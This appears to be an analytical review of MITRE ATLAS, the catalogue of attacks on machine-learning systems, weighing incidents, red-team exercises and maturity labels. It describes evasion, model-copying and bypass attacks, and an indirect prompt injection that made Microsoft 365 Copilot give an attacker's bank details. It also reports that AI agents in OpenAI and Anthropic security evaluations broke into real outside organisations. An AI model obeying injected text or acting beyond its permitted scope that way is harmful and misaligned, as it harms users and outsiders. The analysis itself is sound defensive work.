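One of their three case studies is the source of the ATLAS incident mentioned earlier, in which altered brand logos fooled one part of a commercial phishing detector but not the rest. Phishing pages are fake websites that trick people into entering passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers, each of which detects a different sign of phishing, such as a close resemblance to a known brand or a form for entering data. It combines their results into a score and automatically blocks or allows the page. The researchers published screenshots of 100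 pages that they call "evasive". According to MITRE's entry on the case, the phishers appeared to have altered the logos by hand, using several simple methods.

The study shows that criminals adapt to machine learning and that easy changes can defeat a single model. It also shows that combining models that detect different things helps, since a phisher who distorts a logo still needs a form to collect the password.

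The claim about gradients is narrower than the title suggests. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the team could not identify an attacker who computes gradients for real attacks. The 100 pages came from one detector and represent one type of crime. Anyone looking through screenshots will also notice a distorted logo but may miss a subtler change. In a 2020 exercise on one of Microsoft's own products, the company's red team fooled a model with changes to an image that people couldn't see. Screenshots of the 100 pages are therefore better evidence that crude attacks exist than that subtle ones don't.

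Later evidence, up to October 2026, has not changed the finding, but has not tested it much. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper about detecting intruders in network traffic, still cites work led by Apruzzese to support the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients. The paper adds reasons to expect this. Outsiders can't see the internals of a deployed detector, and its owners don't design it to answer outsiders' queries. The detector's measurements also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them one at a time. None of the incident descriptions added to ATLAS since 2023 mentions gradients.

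The copying of Claude qualifies the broader idea that real attackers keep things simple. By Anthropic's figures, the accounts involved sent fewer than 700 queries each on average, so the volume stands out only when someone connects the accounts. Running such an operation takes money, organisation and knowledge of how to train a model. The accused laboratories did not need gradients, because they could train on Claude's answers. Attackers seem to choose the easiest method that gets them what they want, but for a rival AI developer that method can still be large and technical.

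Researchers disagree about what the finding means for defence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* treats most defences against gradient attacks as taking a lot of resources for little benefit. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that criminals may not compute gradients, but assumes that they search in a similar way, by making random changes to a file and keeping the best. If so, a gradient attack in the laboratory quickly finds weaknesses that a patient criminal would find by trial and error.

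Both positions can be right, because the systems differ. A malware author may be able to buy the antivirus product and test thousands of altered files against it in private, but an intruder usually can't do that with a detector inside someone else's network. A defender therefore needs to know how many attempts an outsider can make and whether anyone would notice them.

### Who tells the story

Most of what is publicly known about these incidents comes from parties with a stake in them. In six of the 17 cases in MITRE's data, the company or project that ran the attacked system reported the incident. Security companies, which have products to sell, reported most of the others. Six entries cite only the reporter's own publications, and the VirusTotal entry cites no sources.

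A source with a stake in an incident can still be accurate, but readers often have no second account to compare it with. Amazon itself said that the code in its extension had failed to run, and it would have suffered most if customers had believed otherwise. ATLAS names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as the actors in the Claude case based on one report by Anthropic, which competes with all three. That report may well be right. Only Anthropic can see its own traffic, which makes its account valuable but also means outsiders can't check it.

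Missing detail also limits what a defender can do with an incident. To test whether a phishing detector would withstand the altered logos, a company needs the pages, which Apruzzese and colleagues published as screenshots. The VirusTotal entry includes neither the files nor any indication of how the affected vendors trained their models, and a company would need both to test whether its own models would have learned from the variants.

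The better-documented incidents left evidence that outsiders could examine. The Skynet malware turned up on VirusTotal with its prompt injection intact, so Check Point could try the injection on several models. The entry on Amazon's extension links to the malicious change on GitHub. Readers can compare ATLAS's account of the Californian fraud with federal prosecutors' announcements of the indictment and the sentence, six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

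## What do red-team exercises and research demonstrations add?

In a red-team exercise, the attackers write the report, so it can include what access they started with, what they did and what they wanted. Reports of real incidents tend to lack these facts.

### Microsoft's attack on its own cloud

Most of the red-team attack on an internal Azure service, for example, wasn't an attack on machine learning. The table lists the steps in MITRE's 2020 account and classifies each technique as traditional or specific to machine learning, mostly following the summary in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities.

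| Step | Type of work |
|---|---|
| Gather information about the target model | Ordinary reconnaissance, aimed at a model |
| Get in with a valid account | Ordinary intrusion |
| Find the model file and the training data | Ordinary data theft |
| Search offline for inputs that the model gets wrong | Machine learning |
| Send those inputs to the service through an exposed interface | Ordinary use of an interface, with adversarial inputs |

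Only the fourth step required someone who understood models.

*The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021), a conference talk by a Microsoft security researcher, described what appears to be the same exercise. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021) reported the details. When someone requested a virtual machine or a container (a packaged program), the service used a model to choose which physical computer would run it. The team looked for requests that would make the model overload one computer. They could then log in through a different account, make those requests and run demanding programs, which would deny service to everyone else's software on the same computer.

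The red team began with working credentials, assuming that an attacker could get them by phishing or from an employee who reused a password. The assumption is reasonable, but it means the exercise provides no evidence of how hard the break-in would have been.

Anderson also said the team didn't know what logging and monitoring the live service had, so they tested their attack offline on a rough copy, where nobody could notice the failures. A criminal would have the same reason to work offline.

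The published accounts differ on how the team got its copy of the model. MITRE wrote that the team found the model file. According to Dark Reading, the team could read the training data and key parts of the data collection, and used these to build an approximation of the model. According to CyberDefenders, the team queried the model until they could copy it. A defender would respond to the first version by locking away the file, to the second by restricting the data, and to the third by limiting queries. Accounts also differ on whether the team attacked the live service or stopped at the offline version to protect customers. MITRE's 2020 page lists no outside source for the case, so readers can't settle either question from it.

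### Three attacks on commercial products

Microsoft's red team had an insider's access, but outsiders have attacked commercial products too. In 2019 the researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers evaded the security company Proofpoint's email filter. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it checked. By MITRE's account, Pearce and Landers used the scores to train a copy of the model, learned what the copy rated as harmless, and wrote malicious emails that the real filter scored favourably. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* mentions that they showed the attack at DerbyCon, a hacker conference.

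The flaw was later registered as CVE-2019-20634. It is probably the entry that Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) calls the first CVE for a machine-learning component in a commercial system. The case showed that a product can reveal enough for an outsider to copy its model, but not that the emails would have got past the rest of Proofpoint's product.

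Cylance sold antivirus software that used a model to detect malicious files. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini, of the company Skylight, reverse-engineered the product and found a second model that could override the first and mark a file as safe. When they added text from known good files to malware, the product accepted the malware. MITRE describes the result as a universal bypass. The designers had added the override to prevent false alarms about legitimate programs, but it also let attackers get malware accepted without fooling the main model.

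Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song, at the University of California, Berkeley, copied commercial translation services in 2020. They sent sentences to the public interfaces of Google Translate, Bing Translator and Systran, then trained their own model on the translations. According to MITRE, the model's quality was close to that of the commercial services. They also used it to find inputs that made Google's and Systran's websites change particular words, produce vulgar output or drop sentences. The work therefore demonstrated both theft and sabotage, although people usually cite it as theft.

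In all of these attacks, the testers did the hardest work on a copy or on a product they could examine in private. The owner of a live system might have seen only ordinary-looking queries beforehand and a few well-prepared inputs at the end. An incident report based on the owner's records would probably miss the work in between, which exercises describe best.

### False bank details from Microsoft's assistant

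Newer demonstrations often target AI agents. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes one against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that many companies use. To answer a question, Copilot searches a company's documents and messages for relevant material and gives it to a language model along with the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model may therefore read text that an outsider wrote.

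In the demonstration, the attacker gets text containing instructions into the material that Copilot searches. When an employee asks for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gives the attacker's bank details instead and cites a genuine company file. The attacker doesn't need to take over anyone's user account. This is indirect prompt injection because the instructions reach Copilot through retrieved material, not through a conversation with the attacker.

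The published evidence shows only that Copilot gave the wrong bank details and cited a reputable file. In Zenity Labs' account, the victim then transfers money, but the account doesn't identify the victim or give a sum, so the payment seems to be part of the scenario. MITRE's title for the case, "Financial Transaction Hijacking with M365 Copilot as an Insider", therefore describes what could follow from the demonstration. A company that phoned its suppliers to confirm new bank details would have lost nothing. Still, the false citation is important because a careful employee would check the source.

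### Access, cost and failed attempts

Testers can see what the victims of an attack would never show to outsiders. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. It concludes that algorithmic defences had not substantially improved security in practice, because real deployments often violate the assumptions behind those defences. This would be hard to learn from incidents, since investigators usually examine one failure at a time and publish only what the victim allows.

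Other people can also repeat an exercise. Microsoft hoped in 2020 that security analysts would use the case studies to run similar exercises in their own organisations and check whether their monitoring worked. MITRE has since begun to automate this. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts for imitating attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Writing such a script requires knowing every step of the attack, which few incident reports provide.

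There is less information than one might expect on how much effort attacks take. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams* (2022) reported that red-team projects at the two companies typically took between one and a half and three months. At least at Google, some of that work concerned fairness rather than security, and neither company said what share of its projects were red-teamed. The figure is also a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need, because a red team may save weeks by starting with credentials or spend weeks on documentation that a criminal would skip.

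Exercises could help most by recording failed attempts, which adversaries have no reason to publish. Some researchers measure how often attacks fail. In work that Raff, Benaroch and Farris cite in a 2023 review, attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 100% when they knew everything about it. But MITRE's 2020 summaries of the four attacks above don't mention any failed attempts. A reader can't tell whether the Azure team succeeded with its first idea or its fiftieth, which would greatly affect how worried other companies should be.

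### How early is the warning?

The remaining argument for exercises is that they warn defenders before criminals act. *Zen and the Art of Adversarial ML* (Pearce, 2021) told security professionals to look for new techniques in research preprints. To test whether such warnings come early, we need a technique whose demonstration and hostile use both have known dates.

Model copying has been both demonstrated by researchers and reported as a real attack. Berkeley researchers copied translation services in 2020, and Anthropic reported the copying of Claude in February 2026, so defenders had more than five years' notice. The method was broadly the same in both cases. A company that took the 2020 work seriously would have known to look for customers harvesting answers, but would not have learned that the attackers might be rival laboratories.

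The idea wasn't new in 2020. In 2011 Google accused Microsoft of using data from people's browsers to copy its search results for Bing. Microsoft denied copying them in the way Google described. The alleged copying didn't require machine learning, but it suggests that companies were worried about rivals learning from their outputs before the researchers warned of a new way to do it.

Zenity Labs published the Copilot demonstration of indirect prompt injection on 20 March 2025, and others had demonstrated prompt injection before that. The incidents in ATLAS up to July 2026 include no successful prompt injection by an adversary, so in that record at least 16 months had passed without one after the demonstration. Adversaries may have succeeded elsewhere, since ATLAS is missing many attacks. We would see a gap like this whether the demonstration was an early warning or a false alarm.

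Research demonstrations must include many false alarms. Dark Reading's report of Anderson's talk mentions more than 2,000 papers, written over a few years, on examples such as a cat picture that a model misclassifies after an invisible change. ATLAS has only 17 real incidents, so even allowing for secrecy, probably no more than a small fraction of these papers described something criminals did.

Warnings also don't help if the people who build products never hear them. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published the "good word" attack on spam filters, showing that adding words typical of legitimate email could get spam through. The Cylance bypass used much the same trick against a commercial antivirus product fourteen years later.

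Research can demonstrate an attack years before its first hostile use. This is less useful than the term "early warning" suggests, because defenders learn what to look for but not when, or whether, anyone will try it.

### Eight "real-world" cases under review

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) gives the most detailed criticism of demonstrations as evidence. It mainly asks whether ordinary companies should pay for robust models, which are hard to fool with altered inputs. These models cost more to train and are usually less accurate, so the paper uses a simple cost model to compare them with ordinary models. It also reviews eight supposedly real-world attacks to see whether the danger was as great as claimed.

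Most of the eight came from ATLAS. Raff and colleagues removed every case that lacked another detailed reference, as well as cases such as Tay where the attackers relied only on human effort. They then added some well-known papers that claimed to be practical. They counted an attack as real-world if someone acted with malice against an organisation that did not want it to happen, outside an academic setting. They found that the supposed examples often failed this test, for six reasons:

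1. The attacker would have an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. The defender could largely prevent the attack, or its success, with existing methods outside machine learning.
4. The attack took place in a purely academic setting, with curated data and no complete system.
5. Academics attacked a realistic or even a production system, but without malice, and it isn't clear who would want to do the same.
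6. A third party told the victim about the weakness and the victim responded. An adversary would have the means and the motive, but perhaps nobody has confirmed an attack in the wild.

| Case | Reasons that apply | What Raff and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance bypass | 6 | A robust model, as one of the few workable options |
| Copying of translation services | 2, 4, 5 | No defence needed |
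| Clearview AI's exposed files | 6 | Better storage of data and shorter answers to queries, with a robust model as part of the solution |
| Printed patch on a hat that confuses face recognition | 1, 2, 4 | Cropping the image, or a person who checks it |
| Proofpoint evasion | 2, 6 | No particular defence needed |
| Shanghai tax fraud | 3 | Fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key |
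| Bing's alleged copying of Google results | None | No defence needed |
| Sound that fools speaker recognition | 2, 3, 4 | Accepting only registered devices |

These reasons don't all reduce the risk in the same way. If reason 1 or 2 applies, criminals probably won't use the attack. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* makes both reasons more credible, because it gives evidence that actual attackers use simple tactics. Reason 3 is about the defender and doesn't make an attack unreal, since it applies to the Shanghai fraud, which real criminals carried out. Reason 6 hardly makes an attack less worrying. If a researcher finds a hole that a criminal would want to use, it is worth fixing whether or not a criminal found it first.

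The Cylance verdict most supports the use of exercises. Raff and colleagues are sceptical of robust models in general, but here they consider them one of the few workable defences. Home users could buy the product, so anyone could study it for as long as they liked. A demonstration by outsiders is strong evidence in such a case because criminals could have had the same access.

Raff and colleagues argue that stealing the translation services' models would not be worth the trouble. The attack copied one language pair, but a commercial service supports over 100 languages. Copying every pair would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times and collecting real sentences in each language. With that much work, the thief might as well build a translation system from scratch.

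This argument assumes that the thief wants the whole product. A company that sells translations between two languages needs to copy only that pair. Raff and colleagues also thought that stealing a model made little sense, since the thief would always be behind the victim. By Anthropic's account, three laboratories did it to get particular skills from Claude. Being slightly behind a leading model may be attractive if it saves enough time and money. The review also leaves out the second half of the Berkeley work, in which the copied model helped to sabotage translations on live websites. Reason 4 is also a poor fit for researchers who queried three commercial services.

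The Proofpoint verdict is more convincing. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the researchers attacked one part of a system whose other parts still worked. The phishing detector in the previous section withstood altered logos for the same reason. But Raff and colleagues rely on Proofpoint's own response to the CVE for the claim that the other parts worked, and the published account describes no test of whether the emails would have reached an inbox.

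Because of how they were selected, Raff and colleagues' eight cases are good for testing how people use the phrase "real-world", but they can't show how common any type of attack is. Raff and colleagues report that they looked for a poisoning attack by an outsider with minimal access to the model and found none. Tay fits that description, but they had excluded it because people typed the messages themselves. Their rule about references would also exclude the Azure exercise if they relied on an entry like MITRE's 2020 one, which listed no source.

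Defenders of red-team work can reply that a demonstration is meant to show only that an attack is possible. Anderson distinguished possible attacks from current threats in 2021, when, according to Dark Reading, he told companies that machine learning exposed them to risk "even though the threat does not currently exist in your space." Microsoft has its AI Red Team find problems and a different team measure how much of a threat they might be.

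The reply is correct, and Raff and colleagues accept part of it. They consider research on attacks worthwhile even if no real attacks ever occur, because it shows what models actually learn. But the reply also implies that ten demonstrations of a technique don't make it more common than a technique with one. The technique may just be easy to demonstrate or interest more researchers. The reply also doesn't address reasons 1 and 2, since an attack can be possible and still be useless to everyone except the researcher.

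### Who chooses the exercises?

A catalogue can contain only the exercises that someone chose to run and publish. In 2020 these largely reflected the founders' interests. Two of the first 11 cases were Microsoft exercises on Microsoft systems, and one was an exercise by MITRE's own red team. Security companies now contribute a lot of the material, and Zenity is the clearest example.

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, launched a public list of attacks on generative AI, modelled on ATLAS, in October 2024 and described itself as the leader in securing enterprise copilots (Zenity, 2024). MITRE began to adopt entries from the list in March 2025. By Zenity Labs' count, MITRE added eight techniques and four sub-techniques along with the Copilot case.

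MITRE's September 2025 release added 15 entries to the catalogue. Fourteen of them match a list of seven techniques and seven sub-techniques for attacking agents that Zenity says it developed with MITRE. They include planting false memories in an agent, changing its configuration, finding out which tools it can use, and making it send data out through those tools. The catalogue then had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. If all 12 entries from March were still in it, Zenity had helped to write 26 of the 112 entries, or nearly a quarter.

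MITRE has good reasons to let a company like Zenity contribute to ATLAS. Few organisations study agents full-time, and Zenity has presented its research at Black Hat, a major security conference. It drew on other people's published work as well as its own. Without such help, MITRE would have taken longer to cover agents, which ATLAS users were already deploying.

Zenity also benefits commercially. In a later article, it tells security leaders that buyers increasingly check whether a vendor matches its detections to ATLAS techniques, and calls this "a procurement signal". A company that helps write the list is likely to score well against it, even if it exaggerates nothing, because it naturally researches the attacks its product is meant to stop.

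Other vendors also value a place in the catalogue. Trend Micro promoted its case study, about poisoning an AI model through its supply chain, as "both rare and highly impactful" because ATLAS had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. The number of accepted cases is not evidence of how dangerous any one of them is.

Commercial incentives mostly skew which attacks get studied. Readers can test a claim that Copilot gives false bank details, and Microsoft would have every reason to object if the claim were wrong. But readers can't see the attacks that nobody had a commercial reason to study. Workplace assistants connected to company documents are well covered because companies buy protection for them. A model that a hospital or local authority built for itself may have weaknesses that no vendor would earn anything by demonstrating. An increase in entries about agents may therefore reflect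 growth in the market for protecting them as well as growth in the threat.

Raff and colleagues also have commercial interests. Two of the three listed addresses at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, and the paper recommends that some organisations have their own staff or an outside specialist assess their machine-learning risks. Booz Allen later joined the companies that help MITRE extend ATLAS.

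The evidence behind vendor contributions also varies. Zenity's article describes five techniques that MITRE added in its first update of 2026. One of them, AI Service API, came from SesameOp, malware used in real espionage. Another, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages that lure an AI agent into clicking a link or running code. Zenity illustrates this technique with an example, labelled hypothetical, about a purchasing department.

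## How are cases and techniques labelled by the evidence behind them?

ATLAS labels each attack as an Incident or an Exercise. It gives each technique a maturity level based on the strongest evidence that anyone has used it or shown that it works. The Shanghai tax fraud, for example, is an Incident, and the technique used in it, Evade AI Model, is Realized, the highest of the three levels.

The original matrix had neither label. MITRE put the heading "Summary of Incident" above all 11 cases on its 2020 page, including Microsoft's red-team exercises. In an earlier version of the page, MITRE called the cases "real world attacks on production ML systems" and listed fully equipped red teams among the attackers. Readers had to work out from each description whether the attacker was hostile.

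### Feasible, Demonstrated and Realized

MITRE introduced technique maturity in version 5.0.0 of the data, in September 2025, and defined three levels:

- Feasible: somebody has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red-team exercise or a demonstration has shown that the technique is effective on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident targeting an AI-enabled system.

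At first the level was a field in the data file, which few analysts are likely to open. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter announced a filter for the matrix on the ATLAS website that lets visitors hide techniques below a chosen level.

Infer Training Data Membership is an example of a Feasible technique. The attacker has a record, such as one patient's details, and wants to know whether a model was trained on it. If the model was trained only on cancer patients, confirming that the record was used reveals the patient's diagnosis. MITRE describes two ways attackers can do this. They can train a substitute for the model and study that, or look for patterns in the scores the real model gives its predictions.

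Indirect prompt injection is labelled Demonstrated. Zenity's attack on Copilot is the kind of evidence this level requires, because it worked on a product that companies use but involved no criminals.

Extract AI Model, MITRE's name for model extraction, is Realized. Anthropic's report about the copying of Claude would be enough for that level.

MITRE has a separate entry, Train Proxy via Replication, that describes almost the same steps as Extract AI Model in almost the same words. The entries differ in the attacker's purpose. In Extract AI Model the attacker wants the copy itself, whereas a proxy is a copy used to prepare another attack. MITRE rates the proxy entry only Demonstrated because, although adversaries have copied models to own them, the only people in ATLAS who have copied a model to practise an attack are testers.

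The middle level, Demonstrated, requires only a "realistic" system, so a good test copy could qualify. MITRE's 2020 conditions for case studies were stricter and required a production system.

### How does a technique get its level?

MITRE's release note defines the levels but does not explain how staff assign them. The entries in the data file suggest that the levels mostly follow ATLAS's own case studies.

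MITRE gives different ratings to two techniques in which attackers read published research to learn about a target. It rates Pre-Print Repositories, which covers papers that haven't been peer-reviewed yet, as Demonstrated, but rates Journals and Conference Proceedings as Feasible. Reading a journal isn't harder than reading a preprint, so the ratings probably differ because testers in some case study used preprints and no case study mentions journals.

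Deepfake-Assisted Phishing is a more serious example. MITRE added it in April 2026 and rates it Feasible, the level for techniques shown only in research. Yet the technique's description refers to extensive campaigns against individuals and large losses by businesses. It cites an FBI warning and ten records from the AI Incident Database, one of which concerns an alleged fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

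This rating probably reflects the lack of a MITRE case study. Outside reports don't seem to count until MITRE turns one into a case study, and an entry without one seems to start at Feasible. The rating could also be defended on the grounds that a Realized technique must have been part of an incident that targeted an AI-enabled system, while a caller with a cloned voice targets a person. But ordinary Phishing also targets a person, and MITRE rates it Realized. If the lack of a case study is the reason, a Feasible label can mean either "only researchers have done this" or "MITRE hasn't written up a case yet", and a defender would respond to those very differently.

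MITRE also seems to label a general technique at least as high as the highest of its sub-techniques, which are more specific versions of the same method. This holds for all 20 techniques that have sub-techniques among the entries numbered AML.T0000 to AML.T0089. It makes sense, because anyone who uses a specific version has also used the general one. The general technique's label is therefore a poor guide to how well-established a particular attack is.

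A technique's level can also depend on which techniques an analyst matches to a case. MITRE rates Training Data Poisoning as Realized, and Tay is one incident that would justify this. MITRE rates Poison AI Model as only Demonstrated, although that entry covers training a model on poisoned data, among other methods. If Tay's training data was poisoned and its behaviour changed as a result, both techniques should be Realized. Perhaps MITRE matched Tay to the first technique but not the second.

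### Counting techniques by level

The table counts the same numbered range of entries in release 2026.07, including sub-techniques. It separates entries that MITRE assigns to at least one type of AI system from those it assigns only to the platform "Enterprise", which are mostly ordinary intrusion methods such as phishing and using stolen accounts.

| Level | Enterprise only | At least one type of AI system | Total |
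|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Demonstrated | 13 | 57 | 70 |
| Realized | 20 | 37 | 57 |
| Total | 37 | 105 | 142 |

Entries with higher numbers are missing from this count. They are mostly newer, so the proportions for the whole catalogue may differ.

Of the entries, 57 (about 40%) are Realized, although only 18 case studies in the catalogue are labelled as incidents, because one incident has many steps and each step can raise a different technique to Realized. The theft of emails through the postmark-mcp package would be enough by itself to raise three: AI Agent Tool (as a route into the supply chain), Poisoned AI Agent Tool, and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation.

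More than half of the Enterprise entries are Realized (20 of 37), compared with about a third of the entries for AI systems (37 of 105). A chart of all Realized techniques would therefore exaggerate how much adversaries have done to AI models specifically. The difference fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that many attacks in their own collection of incidents exploited familiar security failures.

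The contrast is sharper for AI agents. Of the 15 entries in the range that apply only to agents, three are Realized, 11 are Demonstrated and one is Feasible. The three Realized entries are the ones that fit the postmark-mcp theft.

The 15 entries that MITRE added in September 2025, nearly all from its work with Zenity, show the same pattern. By July 2026, one was Realized and the other 14 were Demonstrated. Ten months is a short time, but a security team that had planned around all 15 would have prepared for 14 attacks that ATLAS does not record an adversary using.

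### What a higher level doesn't mean

The three levels rank evidence by type. The distance between them has no meaning, and they aren't probabilities. For instance, Training Data Poisoning and Phishing are both Realized, but ATLAS has a handful of poisoning incidents, the best known from 2016, while criminals send phishing messages every day.

One incident is enough to raise a technique's rating, whatever the target. A hospital that uses a model to read X-rays will find Evade AI Model rated at the top level, but the incidents behind that rating involve phishing pages, identity checks and a tax office. None of them is evidence that anyone has tried to fool a medical model.

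The variant matters as much as the target. Craft Adversarial Data, which covers altering an input to fool a model, is Realized. MITRE lists five sub-techniques for it:

| Sub-technique | What the attacker does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| White-Box Optimization | Calculates the best changes with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Optimization | Finds changes by repeatedly querying the model | Demonstrated |
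| Black-Box Transfer | Calculates changes on a substitute model and uses them on the real one | Demonstrated |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger | Adds a signal that a poisoned model has learned to react to | Demonstrated |
| Manual Modification | Changes the input by hand, with some trial and error | Realized |

Only the crudest method is labelled Realized. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly found that real attackers don't compute gradients, but the evidence isn't independent because their phishing case is also in ATLAS. A company that read only the general entry might pay for a defence against calculated changes because attackers had altered logos by hand.

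A technique has to be effective to be labelled Demonstrated. Realized is a higher level, but its definition, read literally, only requires that a threat actor has used the technique. A technique could therefore be labelled Realized even if the attack failed.

MITRE rates LLM Prompt Injection as Realized, even though no incident in ATLAS clearly shows an adversary using it to take over someone else's assistant. This may be because the entry also covers people who type malicious prompts themselves to misuse a model, which MITRE calls Direct injection. The users in the Storm-2139 operation may well have done this to get forbidden images. Another possibility is that MITRE counts failed attempts, such as the instructions in the Skynet malware. That wouldn't quite fit its other ratings, because Skynet's instructions would have reached the detector's model inside a file, which sounds like Indirect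 injection, and MITRE rates Indirect injection as only Demonstrated.

For defenders, the sub-technique is again more useful than the general entry. Indirect injection is the relevant entry for an employer worried about malicious text in incoming email, because the Realized rating on LLM Prompt Injection is weak evidence about that risk.

### Can a level fall?

Under the definitions, a technique's level should only rise, because all three levels describe something that has already happened. A technique would still be Realized even if every supplier fixed the weakness. The level also has no date, so a reader can't tell an attack that adversaries abandoned years ago from one they started using last month.

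MITRE could still lower a level to correct a mistake. It might decide that an incident didn't happen as reported, or match a case to a different technique. It could also rewrite a technique's description so that an old incident no longer fits. It does revise descriptions, and several entries changed on 31 July 2026. The September 2025 note doesn't mention lowering levels. The data file gives each entry's current level and the date of its last change, but not its earlier levels. Most entries share the same date, 27 May 2026, so the dates don't help much. To find out whether a level has ever fallen, a reader would have to compare old releases.

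A technique's level can rise but never fall, so the levels will become less useful over time. As ATLAS adds incidents, more techniques will reach the top level, and the filter will separate fewer of them. MITRE could slow this loss by showing the number of incidents, or the date of the latest one, next to the level.

### Cases that fit neither type

Maturity also depends on MITRE giving each case the right type, which is hard for some cases, most obviously Clearview AI. Clearview makes a tool that searches publicly available photographs for a matching face. Its source code was in a password-protected repository, but a misconfigured server let anyone register as a new user. Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps* reported in April 2020 that the security firm SpiderSilk had found the exposure. According to MITRE, the repository gave access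 to production credentials, storage containing 70,000 video samples and copies of Clearview's applications.

MITRE added that an attacker with access to the training data could make the deployed model misclassify whatever they chose. Nobody in these accounts attacked the model in this or any other way.

The ClearviewAI Misconfiguration case is labelled Incident, even though no threat actor used any of its techniques. PromptRiskDB's page *ClearviewAI Misconfiguration*, which republishes ATLAS data, lists four steps, four techniques and three tactics, one of which is Impact. The Impact step presumably describes what an adversary could have done. If MITRE calculates maturity directly from the type field, this case could make all four techniques Realized. Other incidents may also support those techniques, so the error might not change any level, but a reader can't tell from the label alone.

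PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an attack by MITRE's red team on a commercial face-identification service. The team printed a patch that made the service mistake one person for another. The case has ten steps, several of them specific to machine learning, and its type is Exercise. The other face-recognition case has the type Incident, even though it doesn't include an attack on a model.

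AVID (2023) lists the Clearview case in its database of vulnerabilities, under supply chain compromise. "Vulnerability" describes the case better than either of MITRE's types, because the researchers found a weakness and disclosed it. But AVID didn't choose the word specifically for this case, as the database also includes other ATLAS case studies, including the Azure exercise.

The copying of GPT-2 has the opposite problem, because it involved a lot of machine learning and hardly any attack. OpenAI was releasing the language model in stages and had not yet published the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters. MITRE describes how researchers made their own version first:

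1. They used OpenAI's public documentation to collect training data similar to GPT-2's.
2. They took Grover, another publicly available language model, and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's.
3. They trained the modified Grover on their data, keeping its original settings, and released the result to the public.

The researchers didn't enter any of OpenAI's systems or even query its model. MITRE calls this replication, which usually produces a less faithful copy than model extraction. OpenAI lost control over when a model of that size became public. That may matter if the model is dangerous, but it isn't a security failure OpenAI could have fixed except by publishing less. MITRE treats the case as an exercise.

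Cases where researchers attack live services without asking are also hard to label. In one, a Berkeley team copied three translation services. MITRE labels this case an exercise too, but its account doesn't mention permission from Google, Microsoft or Systran, and describes the queries as abuse of a public-facing application. Anyone may use a public translation page, so the researchers had permission to send sentences, but probably not to train a copy on the translations.

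### Tests that reached real organisations

Two sets of tests in 2026 made the boundary between real attacks and exercises harder to draw. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), published in August, describes the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation that month. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached real organisations during security evaluations that it had misconfigured.

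These incidents began as exercises to test what the companies' models could do, but they were break-ins for the outside organisations affected, which had not agreed to take part. Neither company had set out to attack an outsider.

The table scores these tests and seven case studies on five criteria. A "yes" in any of the first four columns is a reason to call the case an incident. The last column is relevant to whether the case belongs in a catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

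| Case | Hostile intent | No permission | System in use | Harm | Step specific to machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax fraud | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code in Amazon's programming assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | None, according to Amazon | Yes, but it never ran |
| Poisoned add-on for ClawdBot | No | Yes | Yes | None recorded | Partly |
| MITRE's face-identification test | No | Not stated | Yes | None recorded | Yes |
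| Translation services | No | Probably | Yes | None recorded | Yes |
| Clearview AI | No | Yes | Yes | None recorded | No |
| GPT-2 replication | No | None needed | No | None recorded | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | No human intent reported | Yes | Yes | Yes, a break-in | The AI was the attacker |
| Anthropic's evaluations | No human intent reported | Yes | Yes | Yes, break-ins | The AI was the attacker |

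Hostile intent comes closest to MITRE's practice, giving the same type as MITRE for every case study except Clearview, or six of the seven. It is also the best criterion for someone who wants to know what criminals actually do. But investigators often have to guess at intent. The VirusTotal case, for example, is an incident only if the uploader meant harm.

If a lack of permission makes a case an incident, Clearview counts as one, but so do the ClawdBot add-on and probably the attack on the translation services. This definition would suit system owners, who have to investigate an intrusion before learning its purpose. It would also put researchers who publish warnings in the same group as thieves.

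Harm alone is a poor criterion for deciding what counts as an incident. Under it, the code in Amazon's assistant would no longer count, because it never ran. Defenders need to know about failed attempts, since the next one may work.

Classifying the cases by whether the system was in use barely separates them. Eight of the nine rows would be incidents, including MITRE's own red-team test. The exception is GPT-2, which may be better treated as neither an incident nor an exercise.

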